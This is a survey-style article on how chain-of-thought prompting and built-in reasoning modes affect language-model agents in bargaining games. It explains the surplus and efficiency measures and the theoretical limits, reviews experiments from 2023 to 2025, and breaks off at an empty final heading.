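# Chain-of-thought prompting and its limits for AI agents in negotiation and other strategic games

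## Chain of thought and the measures of a good bargain

Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or examples to get a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Researchers developed the technique for arithmetic and logic problems, where an answer is right or wrong and there is no other party to bargain with. Developers now also use it in AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions over many turns. Some of these agents negotiate with a person or another model, for example over the price of a second-hand item or how to divide a set of goods, and they commonly reason in private before each offer. Experiments can test how much that reasoning improves the bargain, but interpreting them requires a clear idea of what a good bargain is. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, so they don't show the limits of the strongest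 models of December 2026.

### Reasoning before the answer

The idea of having a model write out its intermediate steps is slightly older than the name "chain of thought". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, traces it to the "scratchpads" that Nye and colleagues used for intermediate computation, mostly on computer programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then named the technique and gave its best-known demonstration. The prompt contained eight worked examples, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, a model that had wrongly answered 27 to a question about a cafeteria's apples wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

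Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Small models gained nothing, and on one-step problems the gain was tiny or negative. Wei and colleagues also found that a model did about as well as one that answered directly if it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or wrote its reasoning after the answer. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer. Kojima and colleagues soon found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", without any examples, improves results on many benchmarks, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it often helps less than a prompt written for the task.

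Chain-of-thought prompting helps most with symbolic, mathematical and logical problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers that compared it with direct answers. The average improvement was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with the technique and 56.1% without. The paper's own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern, and models did better still when they wrote out a formal plan and handed the calculation to a symbolic solver. In a negotiation, written reasoning might therefore help more with computing what an offer is worth, which is arithmetic, than with guessing a stranger's limit from the tone of a message.

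Bargaining agents also need to keep their reasoning hidden. A buyer who writes "I can go up to 100" where the seller can read it loses most of what it could have gained from the bargain. Designers therefore give the agent a private scratchpad, where it writes its reasoning before its message and the other party never sees it. In the simulator from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), each turn starts with a private "Thought" block, followed by the commands that make an offer or send a message.

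A reasoning mode differs from chain-of-thought prompting, even if the resulting text looks similar. It is a setting in which a model trained to reason at length does so before answering. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces the development of such models from OpenAI's o1, which learned extended thinking through reinforcement learning, to DeepSeek-R1 and then Qwen3, which has a switch for turning the thinking on or off. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas the developer of a reasoning mode has already changed them so that the model tries approaches, checks them and drops the ones that fail. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advised users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step" because the models reason anyway.

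This makes experiments awkward, because measuring what reasoning adds requires a condition without it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than when it was simply asked for a short answer. The gain was 16.0 points when the experimenters instead began the short answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words. Some current models can't be tested without reasoning at all. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to turn thinking off. So when a reasoning prompt barely changes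 a model's bargains, reasoning may not help there, or the model may already have been reasoning without the prompt.

### One price, two private limits

The simplest bargaining game has one seller, one buyer and one item. Each side has a reservation price, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept, and neither knows the other's. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues use, both parties see a description of the item, its past market prices and every offer and message so far. If they agree on a price p, a buyer with limit b gains b − p and a seller with limit s gains p − s. If they don't agree, neither gains anything.

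The gains from trade are the total value a deal creates, which is b − s when that is positive. If the buyer's limit b is 100 and the seller's limit s is 60, the gains from trade are 40. At a price of 85, the buyer gets 15, a surplus share of 15/40 = 0.375, and the seller gets 25, a share of 0.625. The two shares always sum to one. If the pair had failed to agree, they would have lost all 40.

The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. It depends on both sides, since either can refuse a deal, and a higher rate is not always better. If the buyer will pay at most 60 and the seller will accept no less than 100, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal, so they should not agree. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 listings with no mutually acceptable price among the 600 in their tournament, to catch models that agree to anything.

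Surplus share is meaningful only alongside deal rate, because it counts only the negotiations that closed. If the gains from trade are the same size in every negotiation, an agent that closes half of them with a share of 0.7 captures 35% of the available surplus. An agent that closes 95% of them with a share of 0.5 captures 47.5%, despite its lower share.

The final price also depends on the anchor, an early number, usually the first offer, that pulls the price towards it. Galinsky and Mussweiler demonstrated this effect in 2001. In Bergemann and colleagues' game, the seller posts a listing price before the buyer says anything, which may favour the seller however the models play. Every model in their tournament therefore plays both roles.

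### Several issues at once

When the only issue is price, every deal between 60 and 100 has the same combined value for the two parties. That is no longer true when there is a second issue. Suppose two parties must divide a book and a lamp, and get nothing if they cannot agree. The first values the book at 8 and the lamp at 2, and the second values the book at 3 and the lamp at 7.

| Who gets what | First party | Second party | Product |
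|---|---|---|---|
| First: lamp; second: book | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| First: book; second: lamp | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| First: both | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second: both | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If they start from the first row, a swap takes them to the second and leaves both better off. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it can help one party without hurting the other. The second row is Pareto-efficient, and so are the last two, because the term has nothing to do with fairness. Real negotiators have difficulty finding the swap because each sees only one column of values and they have to work it out by talking.

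Economists often choose among efficient agreements using the solution Nash (1950) proposed in *The Bargaining Problem*, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. Nash derived it from a few conditions. The parties do not settle for a deal if both would prefer another, parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen changes nothing. In the table, the product is largest for the second row. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5, on the values Nash assigned.

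When the parties can pay each other in money, the Nash bargaining solution gives both the same profit. If the buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller will accept no less than 60, the product of their profits, (100 − p)(p − 60), is largest at a price p of 80, where each side gains 20. Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. An experimenter who set both limits can compare the agreed price with 80, but a buyer and seller who each know only their own limit cannot calculate that figure.

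### Value the pair loses and value one side loses

"Unrealised gains" can mean two things. One is value that the pair failed to create, such as the 40 lost when a buyer willing to pay 100 and a seller willing to accept 60 walk away, or the 10 points of joint value lost when the lamp and the book go to the wrong people. The other is value that one party failed to claim. A buyer who pays 85 when the seller would have taken 70 has lost 15 to the seller.

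Once a deal is certain and only the price is open, the surplus is fixed, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a better prompt lets the buyer close at 75 instead of 85, the buyer's share rises from 0.375 to 0.625 and the seller's falls by the same amount. This is a real improvement for the buyer's owner. But if the seller gets the same prompt, the price may return to around 80, and the method will have helped nobody on balance. Or both agents may hold out too long and lose the whole surplus of 40.

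In self-play, copies of one model take both sides of the game. Since the shares sum to one, the model's average share over both roles is exactly one half, however well or badly it bargains. Self-play can therefore test whether a model and its copy create value, through the deal rate or the efficiency of their exchanges, but not how good the model is at claiming value. Measuring that requires a different opponent, ideally one kept the same before and after the change being tested.

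### Why some loss is unavoidable

Self-interested parties with private limits generally cannot capture all the available gains, so a shortfall does not by itself show that the reasoning was at fault. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under some ordinary conditions no bargaining procedure makes the trade happen in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The conditions are that the two parties' values are independent, each value can fall anywhere in some interval, the intervals overlap, both parties play rationally, neither takes part at an expected loss, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

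The reason is that being honest about one's limit costs money. A buyer who would pay 80 does better by acting like one who would pay 70, and a seller does better by overstating the lowest price they would accept. When the two limits are close, this pretence prevents a deal. Changing the bargaining rules does not help, because the proof covers all of them. Any equilibrium of any bargaining game, including one with long conversations, has the same outcomes as an equilibrium in which both parties report their true limits to a mediator who applies a fixed rule, so it is enough to show that no such rule works.

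An example that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from Chatterjee and Samuelson shows the size of the loss, here with limits spread evenly between 0 and 100. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of their own limit plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus about 8.3. If the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60, the buyer offers 75, the seller asks for 65, and they trade at 70. If the buyer's limit is 80 instead, the buyer offers only about 61.7 while the seller still asks for 65, so they don't trade and miss out on gains of 20.

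In this game, trade happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules yield larger total gains on average. Even faultless players therefore complete only 9/16 (about 56%) of the worthwhile deals, but these are the most valuable ones and account for 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. The share of gains can be lower when the limits are distributed differently. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed.

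None of these figures is a strict upper limit for language models. The theorem concerns parties who shade their offers whenever doing so benefits them. Two models that truthfully disclosed their limits could close every worthwhile deal, though a less truthful opponent could easily exploit them. The theorem also doesn't hold for every distribution of values. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" completes every worthwhile deal.

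A shortfall from 100% is therefore weak evidence against a reasoning prompt. A fairer test starts with the same model and game but gives the model additional help. This might be a calculator and a search over possible offers, or outcome training, which changes the model's weights by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the result of the negotiation. If the model does better with this help, the difference is value that was achievable but that prompted reasoning alone did not get.

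### What an opponent adds

Strategic games demand more than word problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them and have a fixed answer. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, list the additional demands: searching through possible moves and replies, valuing each outcome for each player, and forming beliefs about what the other side is hiding. They tested the first two on OpenAI's code-davinci-002, in small games with every payoff visible and an opponent who ignored what the other player might be thinking. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the number of best responses from 10 to 17 out of 35 in games where both players move at once, but lowered it from 21 to 19 in games where they take turns. Worked examples that spelled out the search and the valuation raised both to 35 out of 35. The model is old, but the result shows that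 a model can reason at length without going through the steps a game requires.

Haggling is harder than those small games. The seller's limit is hidden, so the buyer needs an opponent model, a set of beliefs about what the other party wants and how it will respond, and has to build it from offers that the seller chose partly to mislead. The seller is modeling the buyer too, so every offer also gives information away. If a buyer jumps from 70 to 80 in the second round, it gives up 10, and the seller may also take the jump as a sign that 90 is possible and stop conceding. Whether the jump was a mistake depends on moves that neither side has made yet. In the game of Bergemann and colleagues, which stops after ten rounds, a refusal that would be harmless in round three can lose the whole deal if made in round ten.

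## Reasoning prompts written for negotiation

In 2023 and 2024, several groups wrote prompts that break bargaining into steps for the model to follow in its private scratchpad. They tested the prompts on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful because some of them removed one step at a time, which helps show which steps improved the deals and which only made the scratchpad longer.

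### Search, values and beliefs

Gandhi and colleagues generated the worked examples for their small games with a program they call a prompt compiler. It takes a simple game and writes out the search, the values and, if something is hidden, the beliefs. It forms a belief by working out which hidden fact would best explain the other player's move. The prompt gave the model, code-davinci-002, two such solutions before a new game.

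Removing the search steps, the explanations of value or the belief steps from the prompt made the model's choices worse. In games where both players move at once, the model chose the best response 35 out of 35 times with the full prompt, 31 without the explanations of value and 23 without the search steps. In two-stage games, it got 27 of 30 right with the full prompt, 15 without search, 14 without values and 11 with "Let's think step by step". Most tests of the belief steps had only five games per condition. In a larger test, where the model had to judge whether the other player's message was honest, it chose correctly in 50 of 50 cases with the belief steps and 33 of 50 without them.

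Gandhi and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players split a pool of books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. There are too many possible splits to check individually, so the model proposes a split, works out its value and revises it a set number of times. When the model acted as a broker who knew both players' values and had to find an equal split, its proposals missed the best available one by 0.96 points on average, compared with 2.20 without repeated revision. As a negotiator, the model doesn't know the partner's values, so the belief steps have it track what the partner asks for. A partner who keeps choosing the book over the balls probably values the book more.

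An expert player supplied seven annotated demonstrations. Eleven people then played three games against each version of the agent, with at most six offers per game. The full method averaged 7.6 points. A version that reasoned about search and values but not about the partner's values averaged 6.7, and a version that was given examples without any chain of thought averaged 4.8.

Each average comes from only 33 games. If scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as they easily could when a failed deal scores zero, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.6. The 0.9 points that beliefs added could then be chance, but the 2.8-point gap between the full method and the plain examples would be too large to dismiss as chance. Eleven people are also too few to show how the agent would fare against a hard or dishonest bargainer. The people's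 own scores were slightly higher with the full method, 6.30 against 6.21, so the agent does not seem to have earned its extra points at their expense. But nobody played against an agent told simply to think step by step, so the experiment can't show whether the structure mattered or whether any reasoning would have worked as well.

### Steps that helped and steps that hurt

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer breakdown using a much harder game, in which six agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. The game had five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party had secret scores for every option and a minimum total it would accept. A deal succeeded if it met the minimum of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and a funder with a veto. About 55 of the 720 deals met this condition. After 24 turns, the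 proposer put forward a final deal.

The scratchpad had five steps in three stages. In the observation stage, the agent calculated its own score for each recent proposal and inferred what the others preferred. In exploration, it listed three candidate deals above its minimum and chose one that seemed likely to achieve its goal. In planning, it wrote itself a secret note about what to try next, which it saw on its next turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran GPT-4 with different combinations of these steps, 20 times each.

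| Steps in GPT-4's scratchpad | Games with a successful final deal |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| All five | 15% |
| All except listing candidates | 45% |
| All except listing candidates and planning | 28% |
| All except listing candidates and scoring past proposals | 81% |
| Only choosing a deal and planning | 60% |

The complete scratchpad did no better than having none. When GPT-4 listed candidates, it tended to pick deals that scored higher for itself, and its proposals stopped moving towards what the others could accept. Scoring past proposals may have done harm in the same way, by drawing attention to the agent's own total. Inferring preferences (from 60% to 81%) and planning (from 28% to 45%) both seem to have helped. With 20 runs per row, chance could explain either of those gains, but not the rise from 15% to 81%.

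The pattern was different for GPT-3.5, which succeeded in 20% of games with all five steps, 14% without scoring past proposals, 9% without listing candidates, and none when either inferring preferences or planning was removed. It also made far more addition errors, and at least 19% of its proposals fell below its own minimum, compared with at most 3.6% of GPT-4's. Writing out the sums may distract a model that already adds correctly, even if it helps a weaker one, so a scratchpad tuned on one model may not suit its successor.

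The 81% is the deal rate among copies of one model, all instructed to prefer any acceptable deal to none, so it does not measure how well an agent claims value. The rate fell to 27% when Abdelnabi and colleagues told the proposer to be greedy, and to 30% when they instead raised the parties' minimums until only 17 deals would pass. With the chosen scratchpad, GPT-4 succeeded in 65% to 86% of runs in other games that had about as many acceptable deals as the original.

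### Correct sums and good offers

In bargaining, chain-of-thought prompting succeeds most clearly at arithmetic. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 35 tasks drawn from recorded negotiations between people. Some tasks required several steps of calculation, such as working out the most points a player could get or how many points a finished deal had given them. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 got nearly 100% of these right.

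Writing a good reply was harder. Five experts rated 50 replies on a scale from 1 to 5. In Deal or No Deal, GPT-4's replies were about as coherent as people's (4.47 against 4.50) but significantly less strategic (4.04 against 4.39). In a richer game about sharing food, water and firewood at a campsite, GPT-4 came close to people on strategy (3.24 against 3.38), but every other model did significantly worse. GPT-4 wrote these replies without chain-of-thought prompting, so the ratings don't show what reasoning would have added, but most of the errors that Kwon and colleagues describe were not errors of calculation. For example, models agreed to unfair offers, and when a partner said they were good at making fire and could give up all the wood, the models failed to use this in their counteroffers.

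Correct arithmetic is not enough to decide what to offer. Suppose a buyer with a reservation price of 100 is offered a price of 85. Accepting gives a profit of 15, and a counteroffer of 75 would give 25 if the seller agreed. If a refusal would end the talks, the counteroffer is worth making only when the chance of agreement is above 15/25, or 60%. The buyer can calculate this threshold correctly and still need an opponent model to estimate whether the actual chance is 40% or 80%.

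*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) includes conversations between two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in which the seller would accept no less than $1,000 and the buyer would pay at most $1,100. In two of the conversations, the buyer offered $1,050 and the seller countered with $1,200. In one, the buyer refused but stayed, and the seller came down to $1,100 and got the whole $100 of gains from trade. In the other, the buyer ended the conversation and both got nothing. The result depended on whether the buyer left. The seller correctly noted its own limit in both scratchpads but did not consider how likely the buyer was to leave.

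### The case for a light prompt

Such failures were uncommon, and overall the experiments of Deng and colleagues are the best evidence from this period that a model needs little help to bargain sensibly. They gave Gemini no worked examples and no game theory. The prompt told it to be strategic, aggressive and patient, stated its limit and listed the allowed moves. The buyer and seller each had a limit, one of ten values from $1,000 to $1,900, and neither knew the other's. They held ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. When the buyer's limit was above the seller's, they agreed in 91.8% of cases and captured 92.7% of the possible gains from trade. When it was below the seller's, they wrongly agreed only about 5% of the time. Prices were close to the midpoint between the two limits.

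Deng and colleagues then tested Gemini against Rubinstein's (1982) bargaining theory. In Rubinstein's game, two parties who know each other's limits take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ. If both have the same δ and the proposer's share of the surplus is x, the responder can refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore has to offer δx, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets about 53% of the surplus if δ is 0.9 and about 67% if it is 0.5. This share is larger when both parties are less patient, and it does not depend on the size of the surplus.

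When two Gemini agents bargained with the seller's limit at $1,000 and both knew both limits, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant once the buyer's limit reached $2,000. That share was about 63% when Deng and colleagues told both agents to be patient and 78% when they told both to hurry. From these shares they inferred discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28. When only the buyer knew both limits and both agents were in a hurry, the seller's advantage from going first disappeared and the price settled near the midpoint. Prompting for patience, moving first and knowing more all changed the price in the direction theory predicts.

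The match is looser than it may seem, because Deng and colleagues never gave the agents a discount factor. They calculated it from the same prices it was supposed to explain, so only the steadiness of the share and the direction of the changes test the theory. Anchoring could produce much the same results, since a buyer in a hurry might concede towards whatever price the seller named first. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), a later study of frontier models, also reports evidence against the wider hope behind such comparisons, that better reasoning brings negotiating models closer to stable equilibrium play.

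The high efficiency is also ambiguous evidence of bargaining skill. Gemini's 92.7% is above the roughly 84% that self-interested players capture in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, which suggests that Gemini held out less for a better price than those players would. In one conversation, the seller accepted $1,000, its own limit, and earned nothing. Conceding this readily is good for the pair, but a tougher opponent could exploit it. Prices near the midpoint don't show whether Gemini bargains well either, since two copies of a weak bargainer would also tend to meet in the middle.

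The "light" prompt still used chain-of-thought prompting. Before every message, each agent restated the latest offer and its own limit and explained its strategy in a scratchpad the other side never saw. Deng and colleagues report no version without this step, so the experiment does not show that Gemini could do without reasoning. The researchers also had to repeat that the limit was absolute, because in earlier trials the agents had sometimes treated it as a target.

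### A workflow from game theory

The most elaborate of these prompts replaces the model's own strategy with a fixed procedure. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a workflow for Deal or No Deal around envy-freeness, meaning that neither party would prefer the other's share. In the earlier example of the book and the lamp, giving each party the item they value more is envy-free.

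The agent starts by treating every possible set of partner values as equally likely. It then searches for the split that is best for itself among those that might be envy-free, given its current beliefs, and proposes it. If the partner refuses, the agent assumes that either the partner envies the agent's share or the split is fair but the partner hopes for a better fair one. The agent lowers the probability of values that fit neither reason and searches again. The new belief in a set of values v is (1 − λ) times the old belief plus λ times the probability of v given the refusal, where λ sets how fast the agent learns.

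By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had narrowed the partner's values to between two and three possibilities on average, and the true values were among them in 95% of cases. Claude 3 Opus kept the true values in only 80% of cases but reached the best deals. Hua and colleagues explain this by noting that different values often lead to the same best split. An error in the opponent model therefore matters only if it changes the offer. With one book, one hat and three balls, for example, it may not matter whether the hat is worth 3 or 4 to the partner, if the partner should get it either way.

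Hua and colleagues tested the workflow in 44 negotiations where the two players wanted similar things but an envy-free split existed. The best possible combined score averaged 12.48. When both sides used the workflow, GPT-4o's combined score rose from 7.14 to 12.18, Opus's from 5.70 to 12.31 and Sonnet's from 11.11 to 12.11. Much of the improvement came from reaching more deals, with the share of negotiations ending in agreement rising from 64% to 100% for GPT-4o and from 48% to 100% for Opus. Better reasoning may not be the only cause, because the workflow also gives both agents a shared standard of fairness, and every test case had a deal that met it.

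An opponent without that standard can exploit it. Hua and colleagues also gave the workflow to only one of the two players, Alice and Bob. Each cell below shows Alice's average score followed by Bob's.

| Who uses the workflow | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.55 / 5.57 | 2.80 / 4.38 | 2.68 / 3.02 |
| Only Alice | 4.88 / 6.57 | 3.66 / 6.18 | 5.09 / 5.53 |
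| Only Bob | 6.39 / 5.70 | 5.75 / 4.14 | 4.86 / 4.57 |
| Both | 5.93 / 6.16 | 5.93 / 6.25 | 5.82 / 6.50 |

In all six mixed pairings, the agent without the workflow earned more than the agent with it. The agent with the workflow looks for splits the other side won't envy, while its opponent asks for more. The belief update makes this worse because it treats every refusal as honest evidence. A partner who rejects fair offers as a tactic can convince the agent that it has to give more. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that deception could defeat the method.

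An agent can benefit from using the workflow even when it earns less than its opponent. With GPT-4o, if Alice adopts the workflow and Bob doesn't, she gains 0.86 points and he gains 1.80. With Opus, each player does better with the workflow whether or not the other uses it. With Sonnet, which was already good at reaching deals, Alice does better without the workflow whether or not Bob uses it.

Hua and colleagues describe Sonnet's results as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side has a reason to drop the workflow even though both would do better if both kept it. That reading depends on Bob's score when he alone uses the workflow, which they give as 5.07 in their analysis but 5.70 in their results. Only 5.70 fits the combined score of 12.09 they report. With 5.70, Bob does slightly better by keeping the workflow when Alice drops it, so the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the margin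 is 0.13 points over 44 negotiations, which is too small to support either conclusion.

Whether a prompt is worth using therefore depends on what the other side is likely to use, which a test against one fixed opponent can't show. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues address this by treating the choice of a language-model agent as a move in a larger game, which they call a meta-game. They estimate how the agents do against one another when dividing items they value differently, and look for equilibria, in which nobody would gain by switching to another agent. An agent that earns a lot from partners who trust it may do badly in equilibrium, because few such partners remain once others adopt the same agent.

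The benefit of a workflow also depends on how the model already reasons. Hua and colleagues did not try the negotiation workflow on the reasoning model o1, partly because of the cost and partly because preliminary tests suggested that o1 did poorly with outside workflows. In a game about two competing firms, a similar workflow raised the other models' performance from near zero but made o1's considerably worse. They could not work out why because they could not see o1's chain of thought.

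## What changes when a model's built-in reasoning is switched on

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, so an experimenter can run the same negotiation with and without extended thinking. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Price of Thought* with three dialogue games in English, German and Italian. Each model played against a copy of itself, with reasoning on for both sides or for neither.

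The researchers switched built-in reasoning on and off in GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 (which they call Claude 4) and Nemotron-Nano-9B, a small open-weight model. For Qwen-3, they compared separate instruction and thinking versions. For Llama 3.3, they compared the original with a version already fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The weights also differ in these last two comparisons, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference in results.

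### What the three games reward

The first game was Deal or No Deal, with three to five types of item. Players could send up to five messages each, and then each secretly submitted a list of the items it wanted. If the pool of items could satisfy both lists, each player scored the private value of its items. Otherwise, both scored zero. In each language, the models played 20 games with a prompt to maximise their own points and 20 with a prompt to maximise the pair's total.

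In the cooperative games, the score is the pair's total divided by the highest possible total. In the others, it depends on how far the deal is from Pareto-efficient. Hakimov and colleagues take the largest gain that one player could still make without hurting the other, divide it by the most that any player could score, and subtract the result from one. In the earlier example of the book and the lamp, if each party gets the item it values less, they earn 2 and 3 points. Swapping the items would give the first party 6 more points out of a possible 10, so the original deal scores 40%. The swapped deal scores 100%, but so does a deal that gives both items to one party.

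In Clean Up, two players each have a grid with the same lettered objects in different places, and neither can see the other's grid. They have to talk and move objects until the grids match. The score rises as the positions of matching objects on the two grids get closer, and breaking rules can cut it by up to half. Clean Up is a negotiation only in a loose sense because it is a game of pure coordination, in which the players have no opposing interests.

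In the balloon game, two passengers in a sinking balloon must agree on one set of items to keep. The set cannot exceed a weight limit, and each player has private values for the items. An example in the paper has five items and a limit of 7. The first player proposes keeping the magazine, ball and book, which are worth 5 to it and 4 to the second player. The second player suggests swapping the book for the rope. The new set weighs exactly 7 and is still worth 5 to the first player, but it is worth 7 to the second. Neither could do better with any other set.

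To score a deal, Hakimov and colleagues express each player's result as a percentage of the best it could get if it chose alone. They combine the two percentages, a and b, with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is lower when the two are unequal. In the example, the first proposal gives the players 100% and 57%, for a harmonic mean of 73%, while the swap gives both 100%. The final score is this mean divided by the highest one possible in that game. The real games had 15 or 35 items. The players had the same values in half of the games and ranked the items in opposite orders in the other half.

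For all three games, the reported score is the average quality multiplied by the share of games the models finished within the rules. A model that finishes 80% of its games with an average quality of 50 scores 40.

### The size of the gain

Reasoning raised most models' scores by a wide margin. The table shows scores with reasoning off and on, averaged over the three languages.

| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Balloon game | Average |
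|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 → 84 | 71 → 96 | 83 → 98 | 61.1 → 92.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 → 79 | 74 → 96 | 85 → 97 | 61.4 → 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 78 → 86 | 83 → 90 | 27 → 83 | 62.6 → 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 18 → 59 | 32 → 86 | 7 → 81 | 19.0 → 75.0 |
| Nemotron | 7 → 11 | 16 → 24 | 10 → 11 | 10.8 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37 → 21 | 28 → 5 | 42 → 19 | 35.7 → 15.1 |

GPT-5's score rose from 61.1 to 92.5, a gain of 31.4 points or about 51%, but the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 31.4%. The abstract also reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's cost by nearly 400%, which would make it almost five times as expensive, while the body of the paper gives almost four times, a rise of nearly 300%. Hakimov and colleagues repeated the 31.4% and 400% figures in the abstract of the version published in March 2026.

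The higher cost of reasoning is not necessarily a reason to turn it off. GPT-5-mini with reasoning was the most cost-efficient commercial model Hakimov and colleagues tested, and it scored almost 30 points more than GPT-5 without reasoning. Someone with a limited budget would have done better in these games with the smaller model and its reasoning on.

Llama's decline seems to come more from poor rule-following than from poor reasoning. In 12 of the 20 cooperative English games of Deal or No Deal, the copies of the fine-tuned version exchanged no messages before submitting their lists. When the fine-tuned version finished a balloon game, its deals were mostly better than the original Llama's, but it finished fewer games.

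### Deals that the models failed to carry out

The detailed results for GPT-5 in Deal or No Deal suggest that these large average gains come from fewer submission errors rather than much better bargaining. Without reasoning, GPT-5 often agreed on a sensible split and then submitted a different one. This ruined 23 of its 40 English games, compared with 2 of 40 with reasoning on. In a German game between two copies of GPT-5-mini without reasoning, the players agreed that one would take four magnets and the other a flower and a shovel. The player due the flower and shovel then asked for the magnets, the other asked for everything, and both scored zero.

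Completed deals were about equally good with and without reasoning. In the English games where each player pursued its own points, GPT-5 reached a valid agreement 28% of the time without reasoning and 95% of the time with it. Dividing the average quality by these rates gives about 93% per completed deal in both cases. The same calculation for the other languages and for the cooperative games gives 87% to 100%, with no consistent advantage for reasoning. The players lost value because they failed to submit the deals they had agreed on, and reasoning largely fixed that.

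Claude 4 seldom made this mistake, so it had less to gain. In English, reasoning raised its Deal or No Deal score from 90.1 to 94.4, a difference equivalent to less than two games out of 40. Its English score in the balloon game rose from 26.2 to 83.8. Better calculation is a plausible explanation for that increase, because the balloon game is a constrained optimisation problem, the kind of task where written reasoning ought to help most.

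But Claude's individual results don't fit that explanation well. In balloon games with opposing preferences that Claude finished without reasoning, the two players averaged 76% and 66% of the best result each could have got alone. With reasoning, they averaged 74% and 72%. Deals this good are hard to reconcile with a score of 26 unless many games ended before any deal. The game required strictly formatted proposals, refusals and acceptances, so reasoning probably helped Claude mostly by getting it to follow the protocol. This still matters because an agent that can't submit a valid offer can't trade, but a better interface might fix the problem with less computation than longer reasoning.

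### Better offers in the balloon game

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 reached better deals in the balloon game, which may reflect better bargaining. When the two players' preferences were opposed, their scores rose from 80% and 66% of their individual best to 90% and 76%. Reasoning could help both players even though they ranked the items in opposite orders, because the items differ in weight and dropping one heavy item can make room for several lighter ones.

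The proposals also improved. In games with 15 items, there are 32,768 possible sets, many of them too heavy. With reasoning on, the share of proposals that were Pareto-efficient rose from 28% to 79% for GPT-5, from zero to 61% for Qwen-3, and from 3% to 17% for Claude 4. Where Hakimov and colleagues could read the reasoning, the successful models tended to start with the items that had the most value for their weight. They then filled the set up to the limit and tried substitutions to improve it.

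Efficient proposals may be a sign that a model understands the other player's values, as Hakimov and colleagues suggest, but a model can also make them by maximizing its own value and ignoring the other side's. If only one set gives the proposer its highest possible value, that set is Pareto-efficient by definition, because any change would hurt the proposer. The results for Qwen-3 and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that they tested only with reasoning, seem partly to fit this second explanation. Both models made efficient proposals more than 60% of the time, but they also repeated the same proposals more than other models and did worse when preferences were opposed. In their reasoning traces, they calculated their own best set well but made little progress towards common ground.

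The balloon game also tested prompted reasoning. In some games, the prompt required each message to begin with a private scratchpad labelled "strategic reasoning". Comparing games with and without the scratchpad while the reasoning mode was off would show how much a prompt can achieve alone. The October 2025 version of the paper describes this test but gives no separate scores for it. The "off" scores for the balloon game therefore include some games played with a scratchpad, which may be one reason GPT-5 already scored 83 there without its reasoning mode.

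### Who would gain from reasoning

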